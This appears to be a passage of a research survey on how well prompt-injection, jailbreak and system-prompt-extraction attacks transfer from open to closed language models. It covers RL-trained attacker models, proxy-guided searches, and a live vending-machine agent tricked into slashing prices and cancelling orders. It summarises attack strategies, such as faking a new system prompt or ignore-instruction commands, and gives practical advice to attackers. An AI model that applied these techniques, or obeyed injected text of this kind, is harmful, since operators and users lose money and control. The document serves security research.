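In the simulated applications, an attacker also needed a good guess about what the hidden prompt looked like. Some system prompts consisted of an instruction followed by worked examples. Queries optimized on one collection of such prompts recovered 99.5% of the prompts in another, while queries optimized on prompts without examples recovered only 39% to 76% of them.

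### Why secrecy is easy to test

Every application has a system prompt, so an attacker can try to extract all of them with one universal query. The prompt is already in the model's context, and the model only has to copy it. The attacker can develop the query on any system prompt, real or invented, because the correct reply is always the prompt itself. A researcher can score the attack by comparing the model's reply with the prompt.

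A rule against discounts has none of these advantages. Someone even has to decide whether a vague promise to "see what we can do" breaks it. An attacker could search for a string that makes assistants ignore their operators in general, but it is unclear what target reply the search should use.

It is easy to test whether a model keeps its prompt secret, but extracting the prompt can be hard. Hui and colleagues point out that a stolen prompt has to match the original word for word, while a jailbreak only has to produce something harmful in substance. GCG adapted to extract prompts recovered 8% of the Poe prompts exactly, although ordinary GCG strings from the same period often worked as jailbreaks on GPT-3.5.

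Scoring also becomes unreliable when the copy is only partial. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, describe a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. A reconstruction that told the agent to *refuse* both tasks scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a fair paraphrase scored 27.

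### Extraction from newer models

The system prompts in the Poe test averaged about 97 tokens. Li, Lin and colleagues collected 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens, gave them to GPT-4o, and tried an existing extraction attack. The attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and even less when the application showed only its final answer. Their own attack, which revises its queries after each reply, recovered 31% of the important terms in the prompts, such as tool names and limits on behavior, compared with 20% for the next best method.

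PLeak works poorly on newer models. In *LeakAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it directly on two Llama 3.1 models and a Mistral model, with full access to their weights. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the models' replies scored between 0.08 and 0.14 for similarity to the real prompt. Replies to handwritten queries scored between 0.45 and 0.71 on the same models.

Nie and colleagues instead trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the target's reply resembled the hidden prompt. The attacker model scored 0.75 on GPT-4o and 0.53 on Claude 3 Haiku, while the handwritten queries scored 0.47 and 0.49. Those results required feedback from the closed models. The team also reports that the attack, which writes readable text, transfers across models.

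An attacker may not need to search for an attack string. *Just Ask* (2026) describes an AI agent that talked to 41 models and extracted system prompts from all of them. The agent needed an average of 4.8 turns for the 12 closed models, 2.4 for the open-weight models, and 1.3 for fine-tuned models from the community. Some models, including xAI's Grok, revealed the prompt when the agent simply asked for it.

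This may be why research on transferable extraction strings has nearly stopped. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) surveys the main extraction methods, and PLeak is the only one it describes as a search for queries that transfer. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports frequent transfer for a related goal, making an assistant reveal the operator's private documents. But the prompts that transferred best came from searches on strong commercial models, so an attacker would already have had to query closed models to find them.

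### Secrets, forbidden topics and unwanted sentences

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, come closer to the kinds of rules that a shop would write. They put an instruction in the system prompt and the attack in the user's message, and used seven tasks:

- Two tasks involve secrets, one a key and the other a user's personal details.
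- Two limit what the assistant may discuss. One assistant must avoid everything after 1950, and a chemistry tutor must avoid medications.
- Three ask the assistant to answer questions about a document or draft an email. The attacker tries to insert a false statement or an unwanted sentence.

In the last three, the system prompt tells the model to follow the user's instructions, so a model that obeys the attacker may not be breaking any rule.

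The team started with attacks people had written for an online game. They mixed parts of these attacks, ran 20,000 combinations on an open model, and recorded the model's activations and whether each attempt worked. They then trained a small classifier to recognize the activations typical of attacks. The search replaced words one at a time, favoring changes the classifier scored well. The method needs access to the source model's activations but not to its gradients, and it makes no queries to the target.

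GPT-4o-mini was the only closed target. The next table shows success rates on the five tasks used to train the classifier, with Qwen2.5-7B as the source.

| Attack text | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten attacks from other research | 73.4% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 58.7% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Starting text, before the search | 58.0% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| Same text, after the search | 71.6% | 44.0% | 23.2% |

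The search clearly raised the text's success rate on its source model, but not on GPT-4o-mini. When the source was Llama-3.1-8B, the rate on GPT-4o-mini was 21.6%, slightly below the starting text's rate. The paper's main figure, an average of 49.6% over five models, is therefore weak evidence about closed models. GCG's 0.7% appears to be one success in 150 attempts.

The search worked better on the other two tasks (a false summary of a research paper and the ban on medications). On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate from 20.0% with the starting text to 33.8%, only slightly above the 31.7% for handwritten attacks. Oddly, it helped only on tasks the classifier had not seen, and two tasks are too few to find out why. The paper reports only the average of the two, so the rate for the ban on medications, the more ordinary rule, is unknown.

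### Product rankings and paper reviews

Some studies test whether an outsider can distort a task an operator has given a model. The attacker puts text in material the model has to read, so these cases resemble indirect prompt injection. They involve no explicit prohibition like the discount rule.

An online store might ask a model to rank its products for a customer. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) took the role of a seller who adds a short passage to one product's description to move it up the list. Their search builds the passage one token at a time, using gradients to shortlist tokens, and rewards text that both moves the product up and reads naturally. They optimized passages for cameras on Llama-3.1-8B and tried them on other models. A lower rank number means a higher place on the list.

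| Model doing the ranking | Average rank with an earlier method's text | Average rank with Xing and colleagues' text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (source) | 5.20 | 3.37 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.26 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.71 | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.95 | 5.76 |

The passages worked almost as well on the other open models as on the source, but not on GPT-5.1. Xing and colleagues estimate that a product with no added text would have an average rank of 5.5. On that basis, the passages did nothing useful on GPT-5.1, though they describe the result as partial effectiveness. Their estimate assumes lists of ten products, but one of their printed examples ranks a camera 11th. If the camera lists were longer than ten, the baseline would be above 5.5 and the passages might have had a small effect. They do not claim to have a reliable attack on closed models.

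Xing and colleagues attribute the transfer among open models to natural wording. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the reward for readability worsened the average rank from 3.69 to 5.01, so natural wording helped even on the source model. Some of the passages also seem to work as advertising. One describes a novel as the winner of a major literary prize, which might influence any model that treated the claim as true.

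Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid white text in 100 conference submissions and asked several models to review the papers and score them out of 10. In one version of the attack, a language model optimized the hidden text by rewriting it up to three times, using the latest review as feedback and no model weights. The table shows average scores when text refined on one model was tried on others.

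| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Refined on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.00 | 9.84 | 6.77 |
| Refined on DeepSeek-V3 | 8.82 | 10.00 | 5.88 |
| Refined on GPT-5 | 9.12 | 9.78 | 7.96 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the only open-weight source in the table. Its text raised Gemini's scores by 1.79 points and GPT-5's by only 0.15. Text from Gemini raised GPT-5's scores by 1.04 points.

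Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to style. DeepSeek mostly wrote short commands to disregard earlier instructions. Gemini more often gave the reviewer a role to play, such as an enthusiastic supporter of the paper, and GPT-5 wrote long messages that claimed special authority. They conclude that role-play transfers most broadly, but their results only partly support this. Text from Gemini and text from GPT-5 did almost equally well on DeepSeek, the only target model that had written neither. The styles also came from different attacker models and differed in length.

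The tests of fixed, human-written texts give a cleaner comparison because every model received the same wording. A role-play text raised GPT-5's scores by 0.82. Adding a command to ignore earlier instructions cut that gain to 0.20, probably because GPT-5 detected the command as an attack. On Gemini, the command and the role-play text each had almost no effect alone, but together they raised scores by 1.91. No wording worked best on every model, and a phrase that strengthens the attack on one model can weaken it on another.

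### Handwritten attacks on deployment policies

The best evidence across a wide range of operator policies and closed models comes from attacks written by people. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early example, a contest in which prompts written for GPT-3 transferred better to GPT-4 than prompts written for ChatGPT did, although ChatGPT is more closely related to GPT-4. The organizers suggest that OpenAI had worked to block attacks already known from ChatGPT.

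The much larger agent contest of 2025 included some rules like those a shop might set. In one scenario, an assistant sells medicines, and its system prompt gives $35 as the regulated price of a vial of insulin. Participants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. In another, a clerk at a medical practice must not discuss any patient's records except the current user's.

The insulin case belongs to a category called conflicting objectives, in which the attacker makes the agent adopt a goal that its guidelines forbid. Direct attacks in this category succeeded in 7.0% of sessions, compared with 4.8% for prohibited content. Even here, the operator's rules overlap with the developer's training. Overcharging for insulin is illegal in the scenario and harms patients, so a model could refuse even without the operator's rules.

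*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that when the organizers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on robust models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to transfer best. The same pattern appeared in the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and the same doubts about selection apply here. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

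Some attacks also worked across many rules. One template, with only the requested task changed, broke the policies in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The organizers describe three common strategies: imitating a new system prompt, imitating the model's own reasoning so that the model seems to have already approved the request, and pretending that a new session has begun. Versions of the imitation system prompt succeeded against every model and every behavior.

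These strategies mislead the model about who is speaking or what it has already decided. They do not depend on the request being harmful, so they should work as well for getting a discount as for getting a weapon. But people devised them, and the contest does not show that a search on an open model would find text with the same effect.

### The missing test

The table sorts the main studies by what they tested.

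| Study | Source of the attack text | Closed target | Rule or task | Optimized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Llama-2 | Unknown models on Poe | Secrecy of the system prompt | Yes, with gradients |
| Nie and colleagues | Attacker model trained on the targets' replies | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku | Secrecy of the system prompt | Yes, by reinforcement learning |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Secrets, topic limits, altered answers | Yes, with activations |
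| Xing and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.1 | Ranking products | Yes, with gradients |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and two closed models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scoring papers | Yes, by rewriting |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | People | Most of the 22 models | Deployment policies | No |

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether strings optimized on an open model can break ordinary operator rules, such as limits on price, tone or subject, in a live closed product. The closest test is by Li, Zhang and colleagues, who tried to break topic limits on one small closed model, outside any real product.

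Persuasion alone has been enough to make models in live products break ordinary rules. Li, Zhang and colleagues mention a car dealership's chatbot that a user talked into selling vehicles for $1, and an online contest in which someone persuaded a model to hand over more than $40,000 in cryptocurrency.

Without a direct test, the many results on harmful requests give some indication of what transfers against an operator's rules. A string overfitted to its source model should fail on other models whatever rule it attacks, and the low success rates for plain GCG are consistent with this. Its best strings worked on at most 6% of harmful requests to GPT-4o, and it succeeded on 0.7% of the injection attempts against GPT-4o-mini. In the 2025 contest, direct attacks on the different kinds of policy had success rates within a factor of two of one another. A model that resists one kind of attack may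 well resist the others.

But refusal results could overstate the danger to an operator. IRIS, one of the strongest transfer attacks, suppresses the refusal direction, which *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* describes as a model's internal representation of harmfulness. A request for a discount is harmless, so suppressing that direction may not help it succeed. The closest substitute for ordinary rules is the classifier of Li, Zhang and colleagues, which gained nothing against GPT-4o-mini on its training tasks.

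Jailbreak success rates could also understate how well attacks transfer against an operator's rules. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that its best method succeeded on 47% of harmful requests to GPT-4.1, but that success rates on closed models such as GPT-5 remain low compared with open ones. It attributes this mainly to separate filters that check replies for harmful content. Such a filter should not block an unauthorized discount, so an attack that fails as a jailbreak because of the filter might still succeed against a shop's chatbot.

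The second concern is more serious for an operator, because much of the protection measured in refusal tests may not cover the operator's rules. Refusal results are still useful for comparing search methods and for showing that plain GCG strings rarely transfer to newer models. But an operator can't use them to estimate how often an attack would break a rule about discounts, or even to set a safe upper limit on that rate.

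A first test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could write system prompts containing rules for invented shops, optimize strings on open models, and send them to a closed model through its API with those system prompts. The researcher would also need to try a plain request and a good handwritten attack against the same rules, since optimizing strings is worth the trouble only if they work better than both. Mu and colleagues' 19 rules would be a reasonable start, because a short program can check whether the model followed them. Live products are harder to study, because an outsider usually knows neither the system prompt nor the model, and a successful attack could cost a real business money.

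## How an outsider adapts without the target's weights

A test of pure transfer allows one blind attempt. In practice, an attacker whose string fails on a closed chatbot will usually try another. They can test candidates on a model they control, send the most promising ones to the target, and use its replies to help choose what to try next.

The practice model can help even if strings made on it hardly ever transfer, because it only has to pick out good candidates more often than chance. Suppose one candidate in a hundred works on the closed model, and the attacker is limited to 20 queries. If the attempts are independent, sending 20 candidates at random gives an 18% chance of at least one success. If the practice model helps the attacker discard enough bad candidates that one in ten of the rest works, that chance rises to 88%.

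### Three things that can transfer

An attacker can carry three different things from the practice model to the target:

- A fixed string, which the attacker sends unchanged. Zou and colleagues did this when they tried strings made on Vicuna on ChatGPT and Claude.
- A starting point for a new search on the target. The text may fail at first, as long as it is closer to working than arbitrary text would be.
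- The skill of a trained attacker model, which writes new text for each case, using what it learned on the practice model.

A low success rate for fixed strings therefore doesn't mean practice was useless. The second and third can also be combined, since an attacker model trained on one target can continue training on another.

### Getting a loss without the weights

In proxy-guided search, the attacker uses the weights of an open model, called the proxy, to shortlist changes to the attack text, then tries only those changes on the closed model and keeps the best. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps in making a model output an exact harmful sentence. Strings optimized on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna never worked when sent unchanged to the 7-billion one, but a search on the smaller model with the larger one as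 proxy succeeded for 38.8% of the sentences. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) applied proxy-guided search to jailbreaks, starting each search from a suffix made on the proxy. It got harmful answers to 84% of 50 requests on one version of GPT-3.5 and 74% on a later one, where a success cost $0.88 on average. On Llama-2-7B, which the team treated as if it were closed, the best rate was 48% with a proxy and 26% with random proposals. Both methods needed token probabilities from the target. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI changed its interface in September 2023 and March 2024 in ways that made those probabilities harder and more expensive to obtain.

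Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model can leak a similar signal. The service reports a training loss, which shows customers how well the model fits their examples. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that for Google's Gemini models, this loss was a noisy but usable substitute for the one an attacker wants to lower. The researchers used it to search for prompt injections and succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on a public benchmark, depending on the model. The injections also transferred fairly well between Gemini models. The researchers told Google in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google restricted the interface so that customers could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs. The researchers argue that the problem is hard to remove completely because honest customers need the same information.

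### Training a model to write attacks

An attacker model can learn from less information, because it needs only the success or failure of each attempt. The experiments in this part and the next three tested indirect prompt injection against simulated agents.

In Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, the researchers call their method RL-Hammer. The attacker model writes several injections for the same goal and the program tries them all on the target. Each injection gets a reward *r* of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

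*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the attacker model more likely to write text with a positive *A* and less likely to write text with a negative one. If two injections out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so *A* is 0 for all of them and the attacker model has no success to learn from.

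On a well-defended target, almost every group looks like that at the start. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the attacker model on an easy target (always the open model Llama-3.1-8B) and a hard one at the same time, and gave partial credit for breaking only one of them. The table shows the percentage of 100 test cases in which the resulting attacks worked on closed models.

| Practice models | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
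|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained attacker model) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Meta-SecAlign-8B | 41 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o | 94 | 98 | 1 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and the target itself | – | 98 | 72 | 92 | 83 | 77 |

(For GPT-5 in the last row, the attacker model also practised on GPT-5-mini.)

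The second and third rows apply to an attacker who has only open models. An attacker model trained against Llama alone broke Llama every time but was nearly useless on closed models, apart from Claude 4 Sonnet. Adding Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small open model trained to ignore injected instructions, raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 2% to 41% and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0% to 36%, but did not help against GPT-5. The gains fit the earlier evidence that attacks made on more robust models transfer better.

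Practising on an open model sometimes worked better than practising on a closed one. The attacker model that practised on Meta-SecAlign-8B broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than a third of cases, while the one that practised on GPT-4o never did.

Training an attacker model on an easy target does not always prepare it for a harder one. Wen and colleagues trained an attacker only on a weak Llama model, then continued its training on GPT-4o, where it still earned almost no reward. They noticed that attacks from the middle of training on an easy model sometimes worked on a harder one, while those from the end were too specialized. Zou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran a gradient search for too long.

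The rates in the last row are high partly because the benchmark, InjecAgent, is easy for the attacker. Each agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants to trigger. In AgentDojo, where agents have many tools, the same method succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's table gives 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet, although the text puts the rate at 80% or more on every target.

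In RL-Hammer, the distinction between a learned skill and a fixed string is sometimes unclear, because the attacker model often settled on the same sentences before and after the instruction, whatever the goal was. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then discard the model and reuse the sentences.

### Strings prepared offline

Chen and colleagues compared fixed strings with this kind of trained attacker. Their method, AutoInject, also trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, but the model can learn even when every attempt fails. A second language model compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to succeed. The attacker gets a higher reward if the new suffix is judged more promising, even if neither worked.

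The transfer test applied suffixes unchanged to other models. The suffixes were prepared on five banking tasks, using at most 260 queries for each. RL-Hammer, whose attacker model writes the injections, was trained on 114 banking tasks with a budget of 3,900 queries. The first test kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied the user's request across 16 banking tasks. The second used eight combinations of goal and request from all four parts of AgentDojo. The table gives the success rates.

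| Target | Same goal, AutoInject | Same goal, RL-Hammer | Mixed tasks, AutoInject | Mixed tasks, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |

The fixed strings did at least as well as the trained attacker model everywhere in this table, but the test was small. RL-Hammer's 4.2% on the mixed tasks is one success in 24 attempts, from three runs of eight combinations. The comparison also puts RL-Hammer at a disadvantage, because the training that Wen and colleagues describe works out to about 99,000 injections per run, roughly 25 times as many as it was allowed here.

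Success rates can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Strings made by the same method worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.7% of the time in one test and 55.8% in the other. Some of the strings share an odd repeated word, which Chen and colleagues trace to the examples they had shown the attacker model. Strings with this pattern worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash for up to 70 combinations of goal and request.

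On the mixed tasks, the strings often stopped the agent from doing what the user had asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed half of these requests without an attack but only 6.7% with one, so a user would have had good reason to suspect a problem. When the goal stayed the same, most models did about as well on the user's request as without an attack.

Chen and colleagues call the strings "offline" because preparing them required no feedback from the target model. But the strings were prepared on GPT-5-nano, which is itself closed, so the table shows transfer from one closed model to others. In the standard version of AutoInject, GPT-4o-mini compares the suffixes, and it was also the only target on which the strings worked more than 40% of the time in both tests. Strings selected using GPT-4o-mini's comparisons may work better on that model.

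### Practising on stronger and stronger models

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) addresses the same problem of rare successes without adding an easier target. Its training method pushes the attacker model to keep its attempts varied while few of them work, and gives extra weight to those that do. Against GPT-5-nano, single attempts succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent and 24% on AgentDojo. Training on a wider range of tasks raised the AgentDojo figure to 52%.

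PISmith still needs an occasional success. Some of the same researchers found that it got none against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, describe what they did about it. Let *s* be the chance that one injection works in a given case, and *K* the number of injections in a group. The chance that the group contains both a success and a failure, so that the attacker model can learn from comparing them, is

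1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

With groups of eight, the chance that a group is useful is 57% when *s* is 10%, but 0.8% when *s* is 0.1%. A beginner facing a very robust model may use its whole budget without getting a useful group.

Their remedy was to train the attacker model on a series of increasingly robust targets, each of which it could already break occasionally. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, as the attacker and trained it on the GitHub part of AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in which agents handle software projects, shopping and everyday tasks. They then tested it on all 560 cases. In the next table, the first number in each pair is the success rate of a single attempt, and the second is ASR@10.

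| Practice models, in order | Success on GPT-5.6-Luna | Success on GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model being tested | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| The model being tested and Llama-3.1-8B together | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

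The second row shows RL-Hammer, which had worked on GPT-5 but failed here. Starting with an easier model helped only if what the attacker model learned from it also worked on the next one. GPT-4o-mini was too weak a first step toward Luna, and GPT-5-nano was too weak a last step before Terra.

Yin, Jin and colleagues checked for the second of these failures before training on Terra. The attacker model that had practised only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After practice on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts (about 34), spread over 6.1% of the cases (11). This was a very weak attack, but it was enough for training to raise ASR@10 to 45.0% on the full benchmark.

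The researchers also compared what the attacker models wrote at each stage. The one trained on GPT-4o-mini wrote commands telling the agent to drop the user's task, which robust models have learned to resist. Later attacker models presented the attacker's action as part of the user's task. This framing doesn't depend on how one model handles particular tokens, which may be why it also worked on models the attacker had not been trained on.

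### Seven models the attacker had not met

To measure that, Yin, Jin and colleagues stopped the training after Terra and tried the attacker model on seven other models.

| Target | One attempt | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained to resist injections | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
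| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

Before training, the attacker model scored zero on five of the first six models and 0.2% on the other, Muse Spark, so nearly all of its success against them comes from training. Some of the skill transferred to models from other companies. The attacker model was least successful against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust member of the family it had practised on, so practising on a related model did not guarantee success.

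The two figures for GPT-6-Luna also show that the successes were concentrated in certain cases. If every attempt had an independent 21.4% chance of success, 91% of cases would be broken within ten attempts (1 − 0.786^10), but the measured share was 47.3%. Differences between task types explain part of this gap.

| Type of task | Cases | One attempt | Ten attempts, if independent | Ten attempts, measured |
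|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 180 | 48.2% | 99.9% | 80.0% |
| Daily life | 200 | 14.4% | 78.9% | 47.0% |
| Shopping | 180 | 2.4% | 21.6% | 15.0% |
| All | 560 | 21.4% | 91.0% | 47.3% |

If attempts were independent within each type of task, the attacker model would have broken 67% of cases at least once in ten attempts. The remaining gap between 67% and the actual 47% must come from differences between cases of the same type. In the 265 cases that the model broke at least once, about 45% of its attempts succeeded. In the other 295, all ten failed. An attacker who has failed ten times on a case should probably change the approach or the target, since more attempts of the same kind are less likely to work than the average attempt.

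The attacker model did best on GitHub tasks, the kind it had trained on. Of the 41 cases it broke on GPT-5.6-Sol, 30 were GitHub tasks, so it may partly have learned to attack software projects in particular. But on the defended Qwen model it did better on daily-life tasks than on GitHub ones, so some targets may be weaker in particular areas. Outside AgentDyn, it reached an ASR@10 of 29.9% against GPT-5.6-Terra on AgentDojo, which it had not trained on.

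Having GPT-5.6-Terra reason for longer made little difference. On AgentDyn, ASR@10 was 48.4% with low reasoning effort and 43.6% with high.

The trained attacker model was also a useful starting point for further training. Training it against Muse Spark 1.2 raised its ASR@10 on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The retrained attacker then reached 73.9% on Muse Spark 1.3 without any training on it, compared with 22.0% for the original attacker. Meta had reported that Muse Spark 1.3 was better at resisting prompt injection. Learning to break one version of a model may therefore make the next version easier to break.

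### What an attacker can do with open models alone

The 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna does not show transfer from an open model to a closed one, because the attacker model learned from three practice targets that were all closed OpenAI models. The attacker, Qwen3-4B, was open-weight, which let the researchers train it to write attacks but gave them no information about how OpenAI's models respond.

Someone restricted to open practice models could not have followed this route. Yin, Jin and colleagues tried only one open practice target, Llama-3.1-8B, which they combined with the closed target, and the result was 0%. They did not try a series of increasingly robust open models, so the result shows only that one weak open model was not enough. Wen and colleagues' experiment with Meta-SecAlign-8B suggests that a better-defended open model would be more useful. The defended Qwen model might be a good candidate,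 but the attacker trained on Terra broke it in 87.1% of cases, so it too may be much easier to break than the strongest closed models.

An attacker could use open models for the early stages of training, which need the most failed attempts, and switch to a closed model once the attacks occasionally work on it. The attacker model broke 6.1% of cases on Terra before training there, which suggests that a success rate around that low is enough to continue. No experiment described here tested whether training on open models alone can reach even that rate on a GPT-5.6 model.

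Few attackers are limited to open models. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5-nano and the GPT-5.6 models, and Yin, Jin and colleagues used the public interface. For an attacker willing to pay for queries, the practice model's robustness seems to matter more than having its weights.

Their attacker model also had more information than an outsider usually would. It received the user's request and a description of where its text would appear. In the example they print, the more successful injections repeat the user's request and add the attacker's action to it. Someone who plants text in a product review could only guess at a common request, so the success rates would probably be lower than those in the tables. RL-Hammer's attacker model received only the attacker's goal, which is closer to an outsider's position.

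### From a simulation to a live vending machine

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test on a real product. GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained for internal use and later used to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to injections. In the test, it attacked an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent could set prices, order stock and manage customers' orders.

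GPT-Red first tested its attacks on a simulated version of the agent, where it could see which tools the agent used in response and revise the attacks. It then applied what it had learned to the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. The live agent cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

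These goals are much closer to a shop's concerns than requests for harmful content are. The attacks also got past whatever protections surrounded the live agent, and a benchmark would have left those protections out. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

The test involved one agent, however, and OpenAI does not say how many attempts GPT-Red needed. The practice target was also a near copy of the real one, so the result provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models. GPT-Red had a description of the system and could watch the simulated agent's tool calls. An outsider attacking a shop's assistant usually has neither. They would have to guess the model, tools and system prompt to build their own imitation, and an attack that works on a poor imitation may fail on the real assistant.

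Feedback from the live product is also limited. A customer trying to get a discount can see whether the assistant offers one. An attacker who hides an instruction in outside text may learn of a success only if it has an effect they can observe, such as an email arriving in their inbox. If nothing arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the assistant ignored the instruction, misspelled the address or never read the text. Chen and colleagues prepared strings offline for this reason. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which would give the user a chance to stop an attack that might otherwise have worked.

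Cost is a bigger obstacle to training an attacker model than to running a single search. Sitawarin and colleagues could jailbreak GPT-3.5 for less than a dollar each time, but an attacker model may need tens of thousands of attempts before it becomes effective. Yin, Jin and colleagues could not afford to train theirs on GPT-5.6-Sol. Most of the cost is upfront, since a trained attacker model can write injections for many new cases without further training.

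Wen and colleagues warn that a company may notice a large number of hostile queries and ban the account. Attackers can reduce this risk by practising on open models or on a different company's closed model, then sending the target only strings that have already worked elsewhere.

The system prompt is a harder obstacle for someone attacking a particular shop than for benchmark researchers, who know the full setting in which they test attacks. An attacker may be able to extract the prompt first, as the agent in *Just Ask* did, and could then practice privately against an open model with the same instructions. They would still have to try the result on the live assistant, where each failure may leave a record with the shop or the company that runs the model.

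## How transfer rates have changed since 2023, and what a low rate shows

Researchers have measured transfer to closed models every year since 2023, but rarely with the same strings, requests or judges. Two papers from 2026 add results for harmful requests. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues searched for a new unreadable suffix on Vicuna. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues evolved readable conversations on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The latest figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for which the company Reflection tried one old injection on its first open-weight model and ten other open models.

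Where a row lists several targets, the rates follow in the same order.

| Date | Study | Source | Target | Kind of text | Failure tested | Attempts allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 | Unreadable | Harmful requests | One, better of two strings | 34.3%, 34.5%, 0.0% |
| 2024 | Hui and colleagues | Llama-2 | Unknown models on Poe | Optimized queries | Secrecy of the system prompt | Four | 68% |
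| 2025 | Huang and colleagues, plain GCG | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Unreadable | Harmful requests | One, best of 50 strings | 20%, 0%, 2% |
| 2025 | Huang and colleagues, AutoDAN with IRIS | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Handwritten, then optimized | Harmful requests | One, best of 50 strings | 90%, 52%, 76% |
| 2025 | Xing and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.1 | Readable | Product ranking | One | No clear gain |
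| March 2026 | Xu and colleagues, plain GCG | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Unreadable | Harmful requests | One | 30%, 0%, 4%, 0% |
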